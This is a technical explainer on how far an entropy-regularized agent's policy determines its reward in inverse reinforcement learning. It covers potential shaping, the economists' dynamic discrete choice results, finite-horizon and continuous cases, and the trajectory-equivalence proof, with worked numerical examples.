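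Different choices of v always give different rewards, so the count does not overstate the ambiguity. If two choices gave the same reward, their difference h would satisfy h = γPh for every action. Averaging h over next states cannot increase its largest absolute value, and multiplying by γ < 1 shrinks any nonzero value, so h must be zero.

Belomestny and colleagues give a quantitative version. They measure the size of a function by its root mean square, weighting states and actions by how often the agent visits them in the long run. By this measure, h − γPh is at least 1 − γ times the size of h, with equality when h is constant. For example, with γ = 0.99, adding 10 to every value changes each reward by only 0.1. When γ is close to 1, nearly identical rewards can therefore have very different values.

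The share of the reward's dimensions that remains free shrinks as the number of actions per state grows, from half with two actions to a fifth with five. If each state has only one action, the agent always takes it, so λ log π is zero and the policy rules out no reward.

Cao and colleagues illustrated the ambiguity with a randomly generated environment of 10 states and 5 actions, where the policy leaves 10 of the 50 reward entries free. They set λ = 1 and γ = 0.95, computed the soft-optimal policy, and then treated the reward as unknown. From six random starting points, they ran a numerical optimizer to find a reward r and a function v that made exp(r + γPv − v) as close as possible to the known policy.

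The fitting error fell close to zero, and the learned reward's soft-optimal policy differed from the true one by about 0.0001, but the learned reward and value function did not match the true ones. Sampling noise did not cause the mismatch, since the optimizer had the exact policy and dynamics. The mismatch arose because, by the theorem, every v has a matching reward that fits perfectly, so minimizing the fitting error cannot identify the true v.

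### A remark that seems to contradict the theorem

The formula of Cao and colleagues adds v − γPv to λ log π. The added term is potential shaping with v as the potential, and Belomestny and colleagues accordingly call the set of fitting rewards a shaping class. But when Cao and colleagues compare their theorem with the result of Ng and colleagues, they write that, for fixed dynamics, shaping potentials "do not describe the space of all rewards" that correspond to a given policy. Read on its own, this remark seems to contradict their formula.

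The sentence is correct if it refers to ordinary optimal policies, which are the subject of the 1999 paper. An ordinary optimizer's value satisfies V(s) ≥ Q(s,a), with equality for the actions it may take. Write c(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a) for the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. The same inversion as before then gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γPV(s,a) − c(s,a).

If the observer sees only which action the agent takes, she knows that the shortfall c is zero for that action, but c could be any non-negative number for every other action. The |S| free values of V and the |S|(|A| − 1) free shortfalls together make as many numbers as the reward has entries, and the policy constrains only the signs of the shortfalls.

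Entropy regularization replaces −c(s,a) with λ log π(a|s), which the observer knows. She can therefore calculate how much worse one action is than another from how much less often the agent takes it.

The previous section's bonus of 1 for heading to B is a change of this kind. For an ordinary optimizer, it raises the shortfalls of staying in A and of leaving B from 1.39 to 2.39, but the agent's behavior doesn't change.

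When rewards depend on the next state, potential shaping is not the only ambiguity, because S′-redistribution adds to it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that an analysis of r(s,a) alone misses this additional ambiguity.

In the two-state environment, a reward R(s,a,s′) on transitions has eight entries. Four are for transitions that never happen, such as landing in B after choosing to stay in A. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that rewards for impossible transitions can take any value without affecting the average. The soft-optimal policy gives two numbers, as before, so six remain free: the four entries for impossible transitions, and v(A) and v(B).

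Averaging R over next states removes the four extra entries. A reward function R on transitions is consistent with a soft-optimal policy π exactly when this average equals λ log π + v − γPv for some v.

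## What had economists already proved?

By 2002 economists had derived the same inversion and proved most of the theorem for a model with no entropy bonus. The agent in that model doesn't randomize, but its choices look random to an observer who lacks some of the information it acts on.

John Rust's 1987 paper *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* set the pattern for later work. Harold Zurcher managed maintenance for a bus fleet and decided when to replace each engine. According to the course notes *Rust 1987*, Rust saw only mileage readings and replacement decisions. He didn't know when a part was failing or when a driver had told Zurcher that a bus was running badly. Zurcher could therefore treat two buses with the same mileage differently, and Rust attributed the difference to a random term in the payoff of each option.

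### An agent with private shocks

In a *dynamic discrete choice model*, the agent arrives in state s and sees one random shock ε(a) for each action. It then picks the action with the best total of reward, shock and discounted future value. Write V(s) for the value the agent expects before it sees the shocks, and keep Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γPV(s,a). The agent picks the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a), so

V(s) = E[ maxₐ (Q(s,a) + ε(a)) ].

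New shocks arrive every period and, given the current state and action, are independent of the old ones. Economists call this conditional independence. Without it, the state would have to include the shocks, because a bus with a bad shock today would have worse prospects than a bus with the same mileage and a good shock.

The model needs a distribution for the shocks. The usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, also known as the Type I extreme value distribution, with independent draws for the different actions:

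P(ε(a) ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−(x − δ)/λ)).

Here λ sets the spread and δ the location. The mean is δ + 0.577λ, where 0.577 is Euler's constant to three places.

The best total is at most x only if every total is at most x, so we multiply the probabilities:

P(best total ≤ x) = exp( −exp(−(x − δ)/λ) · Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) ).

This is another Gumbel distribution with the same spread. Its location has moved from δ to δ + λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If the shocks have mean zero, which requires δ = −0.577λ, the mean of the best total is

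V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Together with the definition of Q, this is the soft Bellman equation.

The choice probabilities follow from the same expression. A tiny increase in Q(s,a) raises the best total by the same amount if the agent chooses a, and has no effect otherwise. The probability of choosing a is therefore the derivative of V(s) with respect to Q(s,a), which is exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/λ), the softmax rule.

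### Where the entropy bonus went

Kang proves this equivalence for λ = 1 and concludes that no record of states and actions, however long, can distinguish the two kinds of agent. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus also treat the two as a single model with two motivations.

In the economists' version, the entropy bonus is the average shock the agent receives with the action it chooses. With Gumbel shocks, the highest total of Q(s,a) plus shock averages V(s), whichever action is best. So when the agent chooses a, its shock averages V(s) − Q(s,a) = −λ log π(a|s). Averaging over the actions it chooses gives −λ Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is λ times the entropy.

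In state A of the two-state environment, Q is 14.48 for staying and 15.87 for moving. An agent with mean-zero shocks and λ = 1 stays only if the shock for staying exceeds the shock for moving by more than 1.39, which happens one time in five. The shock for the chosen action averages 1.61 when the agent stays and 0.22 when it moves. The overall average is 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.8 × 0.22 ≈ 0.50, which is the entropy bonus per step from the first section.

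If the shocks have a mean μ other than zero, the equation for V gains a constant:

V(s) = μ + λ log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Shocks with mean μ raise every V by μ/(1 − γ) and every Q by γμ/(1 − γ). The policy stays the same, as it does when a constant is added to every reward. In the example, shocks with location δ = 0 have mean 0.577 and raise V(A) from 16.09 to 21.87. Many formulas in this literature contain Euler's constant because they use δ = 0.

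### From choice probabilities to values

An economist could estimate the parameters of such a model by guessing them, solving for the value function, comparing the predicted choices with the data, and trying again. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid solving for the value function at every guess. They proved that in every state the mapping from differences in action values to choice probabilities is invertible, so an observer who knows the distribution of the shocks can compute the value differences directly from the choice probabilities.

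For Gumbel shocks the inverse is explicit:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ).

Hotz and Miller's first example is a couple who decide in each period whether one of them should be sterilized, which is irreversible. The value of waiting depends on every later decision. But with λ = 1 and δ = 0, the value of any future state is

V(s′) = Q(s′, sterilize) − log π(sterilize|s′) + 0.577.

The first term is easy to compute because the couple has no more decisions to make after sterilization. The second comes from how often couples in that state are observed to choose sterilization, so there is no need to solve the whole problem. They then estimated a fuller model, with temporary contraception as a third option, on white married couples from the 1975 National Fertility Survey.

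The inversion also works without Gumbel shocks. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*, write the gap V(s) − Q(s,a) as a function ψₐ of the choice probabilities in state s. With mean-zero shocks, ψₐ is the average loss from committing to action a before seeing the shocks. Putting Q = r + γPV into this gap gives

r(s,a) = V(s) − γPV(s,a) − ψₐ(π(·|s)).

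For Gumbel shocks, which correspond to entropy regularization, −ψₐ has the simple form λ log π(a|s), and this gives the formula of the previous section. For any other known distribution the first term changes, but V is still the only unknown. So two rewards that fit the same choices differ by h − γPh whatever the shock distribution, as long as it is the same for both.

### Magnac and Thesmar's theorem

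Rust returned to the subject in a 1994 handbook chapter, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes*. According to Arcidiacono and Miller, he showed that a broad class of transformations of the reward leaves the solution of an infinite-horizon problem unchanged, but he left open how to determine exactly which rewards predict the same behaviour.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, did this sorting for a model with two periods. The observer sees choices in both periods and the transitions between them. Single out one action, a₀, as the reference. Their Proposition 2 has two parts:

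1. Fix the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, the first-period reward of a₀ in every state, and the second-period value of a₀ in every state. Then exactly one set of first-period rewards for the other actions fits the data.
2. Any other way of fixing these quantities also leads to rewards that fit the same data.

The second-period value of a₀ summarizes everything that happens later. Economists often shorten the theorem to "payoffs are identified given the payoff of a reference action", which omits this value.

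The discount factor is on the list because choices alone don't determine it. The reward λ log π from the previous section fits the policy for any γ, and Magnac and Thesmar credit Manski with observing that every dynamic model has a static counterpart, with γ = 0, that gives the same choice probabilities.

### Why this is the same as "up to a state function"

The proposition doesn't mention potentials, but a few lines of algebra put them there. By the Hotz–Miller inversion, the observer knows D(s,a), the first-period difference in value between a and a₀. Write V₁ for the second-period value of a state. Then

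r(s,a) = r(s,a₀) + D(s,a) − γPV₁(s,a) + γPV₁(s,a₀).

In the second period, V₁(s′) is the value of a₀ in s′ plus a term that the observer can compute from the choice probabilities. So once she fixes r(s,a₀) and the second-period value of a₀, she knows everything on the right-hand side, which establishes the first part of the proposition.

Now suppose that a second observer, with the same data, fixes these quantities differently. She raises the reward of a₀ by g(s) and its second-period value by h₁(s′). Since D comes from the data, her reward for action a differs from the first observer's by

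g(s) + γPh₁(s,a₀) − γPh₁(s,a).

The first two terms depend on the state but not on a. Call their sum h₀(s). The difference between the two rewards is then

h₀(s) − γPh₁(s,a),

which is potential shaping, with a potential that can change between the first period and the second. Conversely, for any h₀ and h₁ we can set g = h₀ − γPh₁(·,a₀) and find the observer who would have arrived at that reward. Fixing the reference action and fixing the potential are two ways of choosing the same free numbers.

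Magnac and Thesmar say that their argument extends easily to any finite number of periods. Arcidiacono and Miller caution that the result covers longer problems only with an assumption about the value function at the end of the data, even though the model should produce that function.

The difficulty disappears in the infinite-horizon problem of the earlier sections, where the environment and the reward never change. Next period's value function is then the same as this period's, so h₀ and h₁ are a single function h, and it must satisfy

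h(s) − γPh(s,a₀) = g(s).

Because γ < 1, each g has exactly one such h, by the contraction argument. Knowing the payoff of one action in each state is therefore enough to determine the reward. For this case, Arcidiacono and Miller give a formula that converts one reward into another with a different reference payoff. When the reference action a₀ is the same in every state, the formula adds g(s) + γPh(s,a₀) − γPh(s,a) to the reward. Substituting g(s) = h(s) − γPh(s,a₀) reduces this to h(s) − γPh(s,a).

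In the two-state environment with "stay" as the reference action, the true reward for staying is 0 in A and 1.54 in B. An observer who sets it to 0 in both states has chosen g(B) = −1.54. Since staying in B leads back to B, h(B) = −1.54/(1 − 0.9) = −15.40. Her reward for moving from A to B is then 0.9 × 15.40 = 13.86, while the true reward is 0. An error of 1.54 in the reward for staying in B has led to an error of 13.86 in the reward for moving there, but her reward function still predicts behaviour in this environment exactly.

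### What the choices do determine

In a one-shot problem (γ = 0), the observer can recover the difference in reward between any two actions in the same state. Magnac and Thesmar stress that this fails when γ > 0. In state A, for example, the true difference in reward between moving and staying is 0, but the difference under the reward from v = (0, 10) in the previous section is −7.61.

They identify a different quantity, which they call the current value function. It is the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes action a now, the reference action next, and behaves optimally afterwards. In the second, it takes the reference action twice and then behaves optimally. Shaping adds h(s) to the value of both plans, so it doesn't change the difference.

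From A, with "stay" as the reference, the plan "move, then stay" is worth 0.9 × 17.41 ≈ 15.67 under the true reward, and "stay, then stay" is worth 0.9 × 14.48 ≈ 13.04, a gap of 2.63 (all results here are calculated from unrounded values). Under the reward from v = (0, 10), the plans are worth −0.42 and −3.06, and the gap is again 2.63. The observer can calculate this gap from the choices alone, as log(0.8/0.2) + 0.9 × log(0.8/0.2).

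### What was left for 2021

Kang credits a single theorem jointly to Magnac and Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. He says that Magnac and Thesmar, the economists, proved that a state potential is essentially the only ambiguity, and that Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result explicitly for entropy-regularized MDPs. This gives Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 paper slightly too much credit, because its proposition covers only two periods and contains no potential. But the missing steps are short, and the economists' result is broader in one respect, because it allows any known distribution of shocks.

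Other writers trace the result to different sources. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, say economists have known of the problem since the work of Rust in 1994 and of Magnac and Thesmar. van der Laan and colleagues credit the link between choice probabilities and value differences to Hotz and Miller. For the ambiguity in the reward, they cite machine-learning work, including a lemma that Geng and co-authors published in 2020, a year before Cao and colleagues' paper.

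It would therefore be hard to argue that Cao and colleagues discovered the ambiguity, and they don't claim to have. Their paper adds a formula for the whole class of rewards in the infinite-horizon problem. It also gives a proof that needs neither shocks nor a reference action, so readers unfamiliar with discrete choice models can check it.

They also asked what further evidence would remove the ambiguity. An observer who sees behavior under the same reward but with two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. Magnac and Thesmar had also looked for extra restrictions, but mainly to identify the discount factor. They showed that, given the shock distribution, it is usually enough for this to assume that some action has the same current value function in two states.

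## What does the theorem say when the horizon is finite and the policy changes over time?

When the agent makes a fixed number of decisions and then stops, the theorem still holds, but the reward is determined only up to a separate potential for each time step. The potential in Magnac and Thesmar's model could also change between its two periods. The proof is easier than in the infinite-horizon problem because it can start from the last step.

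### Solving backwards from the end

Suppose the agent decides at times t = 0, 1, …, T−1 and ends in some state s_T. At time t it receives a reward r_t(s,a), which may change with time, and at the end it receives a terminal reward g(s_T). Its policy π_t can change with time as well. The agent maximizes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ( r_t(s_t,a_t) + λH(π_t(·|s_t)) ) + γᵀg(s_T) ].

Let V_t(s) be the most that it can still collect from state s at time t, discounted back to time t. At the end only the terminal reward remains, so V_T = g. At the last decision, each action is worth its reward plus the discounted average of g over next states, and the agent faces the same small optimization as in the infinite-horizon problem. The solution is again a softmax, and the smoothed maximum gives V_{T−1}. With V_{T−1} in hand, we can solve the decision at T−2, and so on back to the start:

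Q_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + γPV_{t+1}(s,a),

V_t(s) = λ log Σₐ exp(Q_t(s,a)/λ),

π_t(a|s) = exp((Q_t(s,a) − V_t(s))/λ).

In the two-state environment with two decisions and g = 0, the agent's last choice doesn't affect its reward, so it stays or moves with probability one half each. At the first step it chooses B with probability 0.8, because being in B at time 1 earns a reward of 1.54. The policy therefore changes over time even though the reward doesn't. With more decisions, the agent would choose B with probability 0.8 at every step but the last.

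### One potential per step

Taking logarithms of the softmax rule and solving for the reward gives

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γPv_{t+1}(s,a), with v_T = g.

Cao and colleagues obtain this formula by rearranging the recursion. If two rewards fit the same policy and the observer knows g, subtracting one from the other gives

r′_t − r_t = h_t − γPh_{t+1}, with h_T = 0.

The potential h_t is the difference between the two rewards' soft values at time t. It has to be zero at the final time because both rewards share the terminal value g.

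In the other direction, take any functions v_0, …, v_{T−1} and set v_T = g. We need to show that the reward given by the formula has π_t as its soft-optimal policy. At the end, V_T = g = v_T. Now suppose that V_{t+1} = v_{t+1}. Then

Q_t = λ log π_t + v_t − γPv_{t+1} + γPv_{t+1} = λ log π_t + v_t.

The smoothed maximum of this is v_t because the probabilities sum to 1, so V_t = v_t and the softmax rule returns π_t. The same step works at every earlier time. This proves that the formula gives exactly the rewards that fit.

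This proof computes each V_t from a V_{t+1} that we already have, so it doesn't need the fixed-point argument used in the infinite-horizon proofs. The discount factor is only a multiplier, so the proof also covers γ = 1, where the two-step problem has V_0(A) = 2.43. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) state the result for every γ from 0 to 1 inclusive, with zero terminal value and λ = 1, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*.

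Without discounting, a potential that changes with time can add a constant c to every reward, which a constant potential cannot do. The potential h_t = c(T − t), which is c times the number of decisions left, adds c at every step and is zero at the end. Adding c to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy because every trajectory has the same length.

### Counting the free values

One number per state is now free at every step, so T|S| numbers remain free, namely the values of v_0, …, v_{T−1}. Different choices of these values always give different rewards. If two choices gave the same reward, their difference h would satisfy h_t = γPh_{t+1} at every step. Since h_T = 0, this forces h_{T−1} = 0, then h_{T−2} = 0, and so on. Shehab and colleagues write the whole problem as one linear system with the same structure. The equations for the last step contain only v_{T−1}, and each earlier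 step adds one new block of unknowns.

If the observer doesn't know the terminal reward g, v_T is free too, which leaves (T + 1)|S| free numbers in the rewards and g together. Raising g by h_T and subtracting γPh_T from the last reward leaves the policy unchanged. In the two-step example, g could be 1 higher in B than in A, with the last reward 0.9 lower for moving to B, and the agent would still choose A or B with equal probability. Adding a constant to g doesn't affect behaviour, so the last reward doesn't need to offset it.

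This case arises whenever the recorded data end before the agent stops acting. The terminal reward then represents the value of everything that happens afterward, which the observer cannot see directly. Arcidiacono and Miller raised this concern about extending the two-period economic result to longer problems.

Knowing g is useful, because it pins down something at the last step that an infinite-horizon policy never determines. With h_T = 0, shaping can change the last reward only by h_{T−1}(s), which is the same for every action. The observer can therefore calculate the difference between the last-step rewards of any two actions in the same state:

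r_{T−1}(s,a) − r_{T−1}(s,b) = λ log(π_{T−1}(a|s)/π_{T−1}(b|s)) − γ(Pg(s,a) − Pg(s,b)).

In the example, the even odds at the last step imply that staying and moving had the same reward there. We can't infer how their rewards compare at the first step unless we also assume that the reward function is the same at both steps.

Cao and colleagues point out that one long record is no longer enough to estimate the policy. Each run contains a single decision at time t, so the observer needs many runs to estimate π_t.

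### A potential that rises and then vanishes

Let the potential be zero in A throughout. In B, let it be 1 at the first decision, 2 at the second and 0 at the end. The two-step problem with γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and g = 0 then becomes:

| Time | State | Action | Next state | Original reward | Shaped reward | Shaped Q | Shaped V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | stay | A | 0 | 0 | 0.62 | 2.23 | 0.2 |
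| 0 | A | move | B | 0 | −1.80 | 2.01 | 2.23 | 0.8 |
| 0 | B | stay | B | 1.54 | 0.74 | 4.55 | 4.77 | 0.8 |
| 0 | B | move | A | 1.54 | 2.54 | 3.16 | 4.77 | 0.2 |
| 1 | A | stay | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1 | A | move | B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | stay | B | 1.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.5 |
| 1 | B | move | A | 1.54 | 3.54 | 3.54 | 4.23 | 0.5 |

Shaping lowers the reward for heading to B at time 0 by 1.80, but it raises the reward for being in B at time 1 by 2, which is 1.80 after discounting. The gap between the action values is therefore still ln 4 in both states, and the agent still heads for B with probability 0.8. At time 1 both actions in B gain the same 2, so the odds stay even. The original reward was constant over time and the shaped one isn't, but the observer can't tell from the policy which of them the agent has.

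The example depends on the potential being zero at the end. If the potential were 1 in B at time 2 and the terminal reward stayed at zero, the last reward would fall by 0.9 for any action that leads to B, and no later reward would offset the drop. The agent would then end in B with probability 0.29 instead of 0.5.

Shaping with time-dependent potentials predates the work on identification. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the bonus γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t) leaves a single agent's optimal policy unchanged, where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The proof is the earlier telescoping sum, with each potential evaluated at the time of the visit. Their agents maximize ordinary discounted reward over an infinite horizon. Devlin and Kudenko were interested in potentials that a program revises while the agent is still learning.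 Using random potentials that never settled, they showed that the agent's policy can settle even if the potential does not, contrary to what some researchers had argued.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes this as shaping on an enlarged process whose state is the pair (s,t). A potential that changes with time is then an ordinary potential on these pairs. The agent makes a decision in T|S| of them, and each of those has one free number, which explains the count above. For tasks that end, the paper requires only that the final potential not depend on the preceding action, so it can be any constant, not just the usual zero.

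### Dynamics and discounts that change

The induction looks at one step at a time, so nothing in it requires the steps to be alike. If the transition probabilities at time t are P_t, and the agent discounts from time t+1 to time t by γ_t, the formula becomes

r_t(s,a) = λ log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γ_tP_tv_{t+1}(s,a).

The temperature could also vary, with λ_t in place of λ. The observer must know all of these at every step.

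The extension covers discounts that depend on the date, but not discounts that depend on how far a reward is from the present, unless they are exponential. Suppose a reward d steps away has weight 1/(1 + d). At time 0, the reward at time 2 counts for two thirds as much as the reward at time 1. At time 1, it counts for only half as much, so no single sequence of γ_t describes the agent's plans at both times. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies such agents when every episode has a bounded length. It defines one kind of potential shaping for naive agents, which plan as if they would stick to their plans, and another for sophisticated agents, which allow for their later changes of mind. It proves by backward induction that both kinds exist for every potential.

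### Continuous states and actions

A car's position and steering angle are continuous, so a finite table can't list a reward for every combination of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the finite-horizon theorem to Borel state and action spaces, which include finite sets, intervals and Euclidean space. They assume bounded rewards, no discounting and a terminal value of zero, and they allow the dynamics to vary with time. The policy is a probability density p_t(a|s) with respect to a fixed finite measure on the actions, such as length on an interval, and λ log p_t replaces λ log π_t in the formula.

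In this setting, the observer can't detect changes to the reward on events of probability zero. For example, suppose a driver gets a bonus of 100 for steering at exactly 0.3 radians. An ordinary optimizer might choose that angle, but a soft-optimal driver draws the angle from a density, so the probability of drawing exactly 0.3 is zero. The bonus raises the density at that point without changing the probability of any range of angles.

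By their theorem, two rewards produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when they differ by time-indexed potential shaping plus a change that is zero, with probability one, at every state and action the agent visits. If we instead require the two densities given by the softmax formula to agree at every point, the rewards can differ only by shaping.

Events of probability zero also occur in finite environments. If the agent in the two-step example always starts in A, it never acts in B at time 0. The two rewards for B at time 0 can then take any values, so five numbers are free instead of four.

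The observer doesn't need the true reward to know which events have probability zero, because the softmax density is positive and finite everywhere for every bounded reward. The same events therefore have probability zero under all soft-optimal policies in the same environment with the same distribution of starting states.

### Testing a change in the reward

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also give a way to test, without guessing a potential, whether a change in the reward is undetectable. Let d_t(s,a) be the difference between two candidate rewards, and let π be the soft-optimal policy for one of them. The *advantage* of an action is the expected total of d from taking that action now and following π afterwards, minus the expected total from following π from now on. Neither total includes the entropy bonus. The two candidates produce the same distribution over trajectories exactly when this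 advantage is zero, with probability one, at every step.

For the proof, first suppose d is shaping. Its sum from time t onwards telescopes to h_t(s) whatever the agent does, so no action has an advantage. Conversely, suppose no action has an advantage, and let W_t(s) be the expected total of d under π starting from state s at time t. Then d_t(s,a) plus the expected W_{t+1} at the next state equals W_t(s) for every action. Rearranging shows that d is shaping with potential W_t, so the test also produces the potential.

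We can run the test on the table with a discount factor of 0.9. At time 1 the shaped reward exceeds the original by 0 in A and 2 in B for both actions, so W_1 is 0 in A and 2 in B. At time 0 in B, staying gives −0.80 + 0.9 × 2 = 1 and moving gives 1 + 0 = 1. In A, both actions give 0. No action has an advantage, and the W values are the potentials we started from. A bonus of 1 for heading to B fails the test at time 1, because heading to B is worth 1 and heading to A is worth 0.

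The test uses only averages under one policy, so it doesn't require computing a smoothed maximum. Checking a single soft-optimal policy is enough, because a reward change that passes under that policy is shaping everywhere the agent can reach, and shaping gives no action an advantage under any policy.

The advantage also measures how strongly behaviour separates two rewards when the observer restricts the reward to a weighted sum of known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study a loss for this case that grows as the demonstrator's behaviour falls further below the best attainable under the candidate weights. They show that the curvature of this loss in a given direction of weight change is 1/λ times the expected sum of squared advantages of the corresponding change in reward. A direction is undetectable exactly when the curvature along it is zero, and the undetectable directions are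 the same for all weights.

For example, suppose the two-step problem has one weight for being in A and another for being in B, the same at both times. Changing them by x_A and x_B gives a curvature of about 0.13(x_B − x_A)² at the true weights. The policy therefore determines the gap between the weights but not their common level, because raising both by the same amount adds a constant to every reward.

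## How does the proof from whole trajectories work, and why does it need deterministic dynamics?

The proofs so far work one state at a time. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) ask what an observer can infer from the probability of each whole trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions. If the environment is deterministic, the answer takes only a few lines to derive. Cao and colleagues, who had already released a first preprint when this paper came out, describe its analysis as closely related to their own.

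### Trajectory equivalence

Suppose the agent makes T decisions and the terminal reward is zero. The total reward of a trajectory τ is

r(τ) = r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹r(s_{T−1},a_{T−1}).

A trajectory is feasible if some policy has a positive probability of producing it. Two rewards r and r̂ are *trajectory equivalent* if

r̂(τ′) − r(τ′) = r̂(τ″) − r(τ″)

for any two feasible trajectories τ′ and τ″ that start in the same state. The totals can differ between the two rewards, but only by an amount that is the same for every trajectory from a given start. Both rewards therefore agree on how much better one trajectory is than another.

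The original and shaped rewards in the previous section's two-step table are an example. They differ in five of the eight rows, but every trajectory from A has the same total under both, and every trajectory from B totals 1 more under the shaped reward. Kim and colleagues consider only rewards that don't change over time, but the definition works the same way for rewards that do.

Trajectory-equivalent rewards always have the same soft-optimal policy, even when transitions are random, because switching from one to the other shifts every policy's expected total from a given start by the same amount, as shaping does. The converse can fail. Kim and colleagues call a problem *weakly identifiable* if any two rewards with the same optimal distribution over trajectories are trajectory equivalent. They call it *strongly identifiable* if two such rewards can differ only by a constant, which requires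 further conditions on how the environment's states connect.

### The proof

Their Theorem 1 shows that the problem is weakly identifiable for any finite horizon if the agent starts in a known state and the transitions are deterministic.

With a known start and no randomness, the agent's actions fully determine its trajectory. An agent that chooses probabilities for its actions is therefore choosing a probability p(τ) for each feasible trajectory. Since log p(τ) is the sum of the logs of the action probabilities along the way, the expected entropies of the individual choices add up to the entropy of p. So if each step's entropy has the same weight λ, the agent maximizes

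Σ p(τ)r(τ) − λ Σ p(τ) log p(τ),

where both sums run over feasible trajectories. This is the same small optimization problem that the agent solved in a single state in the first section, with trajectories in place of actions. Its solution is again a softmax:

p(τ) = exp(r(τ)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)/λ) over all feasible trajectories.

Now suppose that another reward r̂, with its own sum Ẑ, leads to the same probabilities. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

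r̂(τ) − r(τ) = λ log(Ẑ/Z).

The right-hand side is the same for every trajectory, so the two rewards are trajectory equivalent. Kim and colleagues describe p as an energy-based model, a distribution in which the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy. Here the energy is minus the total reward, and two such models define the same distribution only if their energies differ by a constant.

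The two-state environment has four feasible trajectories if the agent starts in A and makes two decisions. With λ = 1 and no discounting, they are:

| First action | Second action | States at the two decisions | Total reward | exp(total) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | A, A | 0 | 1 | 0.088 |
| stay | move | A, A | 0 | 1 | 0.088 |
| move | stay | A, B | 1.54 | 4.67 | 0.412 |
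| move | move | A, B | 1.54 | 4.67 | 0.412 |

The exponentials sum to 11.33, and log 11.33 = 2.43 is the undiscounted soft value of A from the previous section. An observer who knows only the last column can recover the difference in total reward as log(0.412/0.088) ≈ 1.54.

In this example the agent moves from A with probability 0.82 at the first decision and 0.5 at the second. Kim and colleagues define a policy as a function of the state alone, which cannot produce both probabilities. The proof therefore needs policies that can change over time, as in the previous section.

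### If the agent discounts entropy too

Kim and colleagues discount the reward at time t by γᵗ but don't discount the entropy term, while Cao and colleagues discount both. The two objectives are the same when γ = 1. When γ < 1, the exponential formula is correct only for undiscounted entropy, because the proof requires every step's entropy to have the same weight.

An agent that discounts only its reward becomes more random over time. At time t its future rewards are multiplied by γᵗ but its entropy bonus is not, so it acts as if its temperature were λ/γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, this effective temperature is more than eight times the original after twenty steps.

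In the two-state environment with three decisions, an agent that starts in A and discounts both terms heads for B with odds of 4 to 1 at each of its first two decisions. If it discounts only the reward, the odds are 4 to 1 at the first decision and 3.48 to 1 at the second. Being in B at both later decisions is then 16 times as likely as staying in A throughout for the agent that discounts both terms, and 13.9 times as likely for the agent that discounts only the reward. The totals for these two trajectories differ by 2.63, and exp(2.63) is 13.9, which matches the agent that discounts only the reward.

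The theorem still holds for an agent that discounts both, though the proof has to change. With deterministic transitions, λ log π_t(a_t|s_t) equals r(s_t,a_t) + γV_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t). If we multiply this by γᵗ and add over time, the values cancel as in the earlier telescoping sums, leaving

λ Σ γᵗ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(τ) − V₀(s₀).

The left-hand side depends only on the policy, so two rewards with the same policy have totals that differ only by a constant that depends on the starting state. In the three-decision example, the observer computes the difference of 2.63 as log 4 + 0.9 log 4.

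### From trajectories back to potentials

The theorem of Kim and colleagues doesn't mention potentials, but in a deterministic environment trajectory equivalence is the same thing as time-dependent shaping.

Let d_t(s,a) be the difference between two trajectory-equivalent rewards, and let s be a state that the agent can reach at time t. Any two full trajectories that follow the same path to s have the same total of d, so their totals from s onward must also be equal. Call this remaining total, discounted back to time t, h_t(s). It depends on s and t but not on what the agent does next. Nothing remains after the last decision, so h_T = 0.

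If the agent takes action a in s and arrives in s′, the remaining total splits into the current difference and what is left at s′:

h_t(s) = d_t(s,a) + γh_{t+1}(s′).

Rearranging gives d_t(s,a) = h_t(s) − γh_{t+1}(s′). Because s and a determine s′ under deterministic dynamics, the right side equals h_t − γPh_{t+1}, which is potential shaping with a potential that is zero at the end. Conversely, the shaping terms telescope to h₀(s₀) along every trajectory, so shaped rewards are trajectory equivalent.

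Theorem 1 therefore gives the same class of rewards as Cao and colleagues' finite-horizon formula with a zero terminal reward, except that rewards at states the agent cannot reach can take any value.

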